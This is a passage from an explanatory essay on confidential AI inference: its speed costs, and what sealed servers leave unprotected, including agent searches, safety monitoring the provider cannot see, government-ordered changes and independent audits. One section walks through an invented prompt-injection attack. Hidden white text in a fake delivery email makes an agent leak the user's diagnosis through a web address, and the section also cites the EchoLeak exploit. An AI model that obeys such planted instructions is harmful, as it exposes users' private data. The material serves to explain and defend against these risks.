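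Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai offer an explanation that may reconcile these results. Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations, but it adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU an instruction. In one of their tests, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of the reply, adding roughly 2.2 milliseconds, which matches the delay they measured. This delay slows a five-millisecond step proportionally more than a 20-millisecond one. Mozilla's 30-billion-parameter model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so its steps may have been short despite its size.

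Software can remove most of this delay by bundling the instructions. With standard software, an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost 34% to 39% of its throughput, while a 72-billion-parameter model with patched software mostly lost about 1% or less. When a model runs across several GPUs, encrypting the links between them causes a separate slowdown, mainly while the model processes the prompt. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens and about 1% for replies of 2,048. Encryption therefore slows a confidential server relatively more when it writes a short summary of a long letter, though the user would hardly notice the difference.

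## What a sealed server leaves unprotected

Confidential hardware is fast enough for everyday use, while the cryptographic methods are still too slow. Even if the chips and code had no flaws and nobody tapped the memory wires, the contents of the cardiologist's letter could still reach other people, because the protection covers only the server. Some critics also object to the protection itself, because a provider that can't read requests can't see people misusing its models.

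### Searches, tools and other companies' models

A model can summarise a letter entirely inside the protected server, but an agent that searches the web, uses apps and sends messages has to send data outside it. *Apple's Siri AI* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, gives the example of planning a business dinner for six. The agent reads the user's messages to find out when people are free, and learns that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorns. The easiest way for it to find a restaurant is then to send a list of facts about the guests to a more powerful model with web access. The messages also mention that Mike is having an affair, and the user has to hope that the agent leaves that out of the list.

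Green thinks private inference probably protects users from the company that runs it. But once the agent can send search queries, privacy depends on what it reveals in them, and the company that designs the agent may also own the search engine. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, so they would benefit from an agent that shares a little more than it needs to. Green presents no evidence that either company has built such an agent.

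Companies can limit the data their assistants send to outside apps and services. Apple's *SiriKit security for iOS, iPadOS, and watchOS* explains that Siri passes an outside app only the relevant part of a request. If someone says "Pay my mother 10 dollars" and the payment app has no access to their contacts, the app receives only the words "my mother". Meta caps the length and number of its search queries. A commenter on Green's post wrote that Apple's agents cannot reach the public internet, and that Siri answers general questions from an index Apple has already built. The commenter gave no sources and was unsure how such an assistant would book a table.

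Sending only the relevant part protects the user less when that part is itself sensitive. If the user asks an agent to find the cheapest pharmacy for the drugs in the cardiologist's letter, the agent has to send the list of drugs, and a pharmacist could guess the diagnosis from it.

Siri can also send a whole question it can't answer to ChatGPT if the user agrees, according to Gadget Hacks. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Apple planned to let users send Siri queries to Claude or Gemini as well. Apple's server protections don't cover a question after it goes to another company.

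### Instructions hidden in an email

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will read. Ordinary software keeps the program separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives the user's request, the provider's instructions and the contents of any emails or web pages as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to obey only some of them, but the model may still obey the others.

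An invented attack might go like this:

1. The user has the cardiologist's letter in their inbox and asks an agent to organise the week's appointments.
2. A stranger has sent them a fake delivery notice. In white text on a white background, it tells the assistant to open a web address that ends with the user's latest diagnosis.
3. The agent reads the inbox inside the protected server, treats the hidden text as part of its task and opens an address ending in "atrial-fibrillation".
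4. The stranger owns the website, so its log now contains the diagnosis.

Nobody has broken into the server, and its attestation remains valid. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* makes the general point that encryption can't stop an assistant from misusing the access it has.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination in an AI assistant: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. When Apple postponed a more personal version of Siri in March 2025, Willison had a hunch that this was the reason. Forough and colleagues cite the 2025 EchoLeak exploit, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. A sealed server would not prevent this, because the assistant itself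 sends the data.

The most reliable defence is to remove one of the three conditions. For example, OpenAI has introduced a "lockdown mode" that stops ChatGPT from searching the web. But an agent with no way to send anything out can't book a restaurant. Asking the user to approve each outgoing message keeps the agent useful, though it protects them only if they read what they approve.

### Misuse that the provider cannot see

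Ordinary chatbot companies use software to flag dangerous conversations, have staff review some of them and occasionally alert the police. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) sum up the problem with Meta's Incognito Chat as "cannot read, cannot moderate". They expect law enforcement agencies to cite the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, in which OpenAI controversially failed to refer a user to the authorities. Plaintiffs have since sued the company for wrongful death. The provider of a sealed service could not have made a referral from its own monitoring, because it could not have read the chat.

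Much of the checking can move inside the enclave, however. Christakis and Swire describe how Meta's model refuses some requests itself, while separate classifiers check prompts and replies and can block them. The system can also temporarily suspend someone who repeatedly tries to get around the rules, and direct a suicidal user to sources of help. None of this requires Meta to read conversations, although a user can report an exchange, which sends it to Meta.

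Some limits on misuse don't depend on what a request says. Meta issues anonymous credentials that work only a set number of times, and Apple's one-time tokens have a similar effect, so a person who tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden request should eventually run out of them. Incognito Chat also handles only text, which rules out misuse involving images.

Classifiers miss ambiguous requests, new tricks and harmful requests disguised as fiction. This happens in ordinary services too, but their staff can study the failures afterwards. Trail of Bits similarly warned in 2024 that restricted logs in Apple's system might stop engineers from noticing that a model's performance was getting worse.

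Misuse spread over several conversations is harder to detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Aleah Houze describing somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation might look innocent. WhatsApp resends the whole incognito chat with each message, so Meta's classifiers could catch a request that builds up within one chat, but they could not connect two chats, because the server keeps neither and does not know who sent them.

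Anthropic calls its 30-day retention rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", though it expects the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business. OpenAI says it can find such patterns through Private Safety Processing instead. But that system examines stored conversations that belong to a known business customer, so it does not show that a provider could do the same for anonymous consumers whose chats it never stores.

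Other critics worry that safety checks will weaken the privacy. When OpenAI described its plans for a more private ChatGPT, it said that only "serious misuse and critical risks" might ever reach a small team of human reviewers. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 blog post, Perfect Forward asks what would stop a provider from widening the criteria, and proposes that providers publish verifiable counts of how often they use such exceptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests enforcing safety rules inside the protected process instead of monitoring users' chats. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that "there's not much distance" between this kind of oversight and the kind that destroys privacy.

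A public log would give some warning if the safety checks changed. Meta logs the thresholds for its checks separately from its other software, so it could not change them without adding an entry. The fingerprint in that entry would not by itself show whether the checks had become broader or narrower.

Companies may also have a legal reason to prefer not knowing what users say in chats. Christakis and Swire point out that recent lawsuits against chatbot makers depend on what the provider knew or should have known, and that careful monitoring creates evidence for plaintiffs. A provider that cannot read chats has less to disclose, though plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed better safeguards. In favor of private chats, *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that people who don't feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask.

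How much safety a provider gives up by sealing its servers depends on the model. A model that summarizes group chats offers little to an attacker, so checking each request on its own is probably enough. The case for looking across requests is much stronger for models that can help with serious hacking, and Anthropic's rule applies only to its most capable class of models.

### Who can change the software

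The provider writes and signs the software, and a government may force the provider to change it. Green notes that Britain can issue Technical Capability Notices, which require companies to alter their systems and could affect devices worldwide. Apple is already fighting the British government over its other encrypted services.

If a government ordered a provider to copy one person's requests, the provider would find it hard to do so secretly. It would have to list the prompt-saving software in the public log, and researchers could ask why the log contained a version that hardly any servers were running. The relay and random routing would also make it hard to direct the target's requests to those few servers.

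The provider could change the phone's software instead. An altered WhatsApp app, for example, could skip the attestation checks and still show the user that the chat was private. The server log would not record this. Meta distributes the app mainly through Apple's and Google's stores, which makes it harder to give one person an altered copy. Apple, however, controls every step of an iPhone's software updates. Encrypted messaging apps have the same weakness.

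The log also does little to stop a bad change that applies to everyone. Under Apple's 90-day publication rule, phones may be sending requests to software that outsiders have not yet seen. Meta may also hold back software containing security fixes that its suppliers have asked it to keep confidential, typically for up to 90 days. If researchers received a version on day 90 and took another month to find the problem, that version would already have handled four months of requests. The log would provide evidence of what the company had done, and the prospect of that evidence might deter it, but the log could not undo the exposure of those prompts.

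Green argues that a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy differ mainly in their prompts, so a government might not need much new code to spy on people through an agent. An agent with access to someone's messages could answer the question "Is this person cheating on their taxes?" and send back only "yes" or "no". In Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), he warns that officials might call this privacy-preserving, because no police officer would read the messages. Running the agent on the phone or on a sealed server would not prevent this.

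Publicity can still stop such a plan. In 2021 Apple proposed a system to check users' photos for child sexual abuse material, then dropped it after an outcry. But Apple had announced that plan itself. A company under a secret order would not announce the change, so the public would have to rely on somebody noticing it.

### The phone, the saved reply and the employer

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out that even end-to-end encryption can't guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone. The same is true of an AI's reply. If the user saves the summary of the cardiologist's letter in a notes app, it may go into an unencrypted backup. Malicious software on the phone could read the letter before the phone encrypts it, and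 a court could order the user to hand over the phone.

Other members of a group chat can also expose its messages to an AI. In the American Civil Liberties Union article *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, Daniel Kahn Gillmor argues that Meta implicitly admits its AI features leak data, because WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting blocks those features. That seems too strong, since people may reasonably object to AI reading their messages even if nothing leaks. His argument about assistants built into a phone's operating system is stronger. Such an assistant could read messages in any app, including Signal, and the app's developers could not prevent it. EFF wants companies to get users' opt-in consent before this kind of AI can access encrypted conversations.

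At work, the employer may own the account. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the business customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its type and severity. An employee's question that triggers a check may therefore be hidden from OpenAI but visible to their employer.

A sealed server is still useful because it protects against a risk that users can't control. They can delete a note, lock a phone or keep personal questions off a work account, but they can't stop an engineer from reading the memory of a provider's servers.

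### Relying on a few people who can check

Gillmor doubts that most WhatsApp users will ever create a transparency report and expects almost none to read the code. He also asks who will pay for independent checks of the whole system, which includes a language model that is hard to audit even with full access.

Users don't all need to check, though. The phone compares fingerprints automatically, and everyone depends on the same logged software, so one researcher who finds and reports a flaw can protect everybody. Signal's users rely on experts in a similar way. But Green calls Apple's approach a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption", because it depends on a lot of complex hardware and software working correctly. Experts therefore have much more to inspect than they do with Signal.

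Reviewers also have to keep inspecting the system. If every weekly system update got a review as long as Trail of Bits' audit of Meta, the work would keep 12 engineers busy full time. Reviewers could avoid most of that work by examining only what had changed, but the changes are harder to find without source code and reproducible builds. Perfect Forward describes reverse-engineering NVIDIA's confidential mode for much of 2025, and reports that the lack of public documentation was a serious limit.

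Bug bounties help to pay for independent review, but only when a researcher finds a flaw. Someone who spends three months on a release and finds none usually earns nothing, even though that result is valuable reassurance for users. Ordinary users also can't easily find out whether anyone independent has examined the version now handling their requests.
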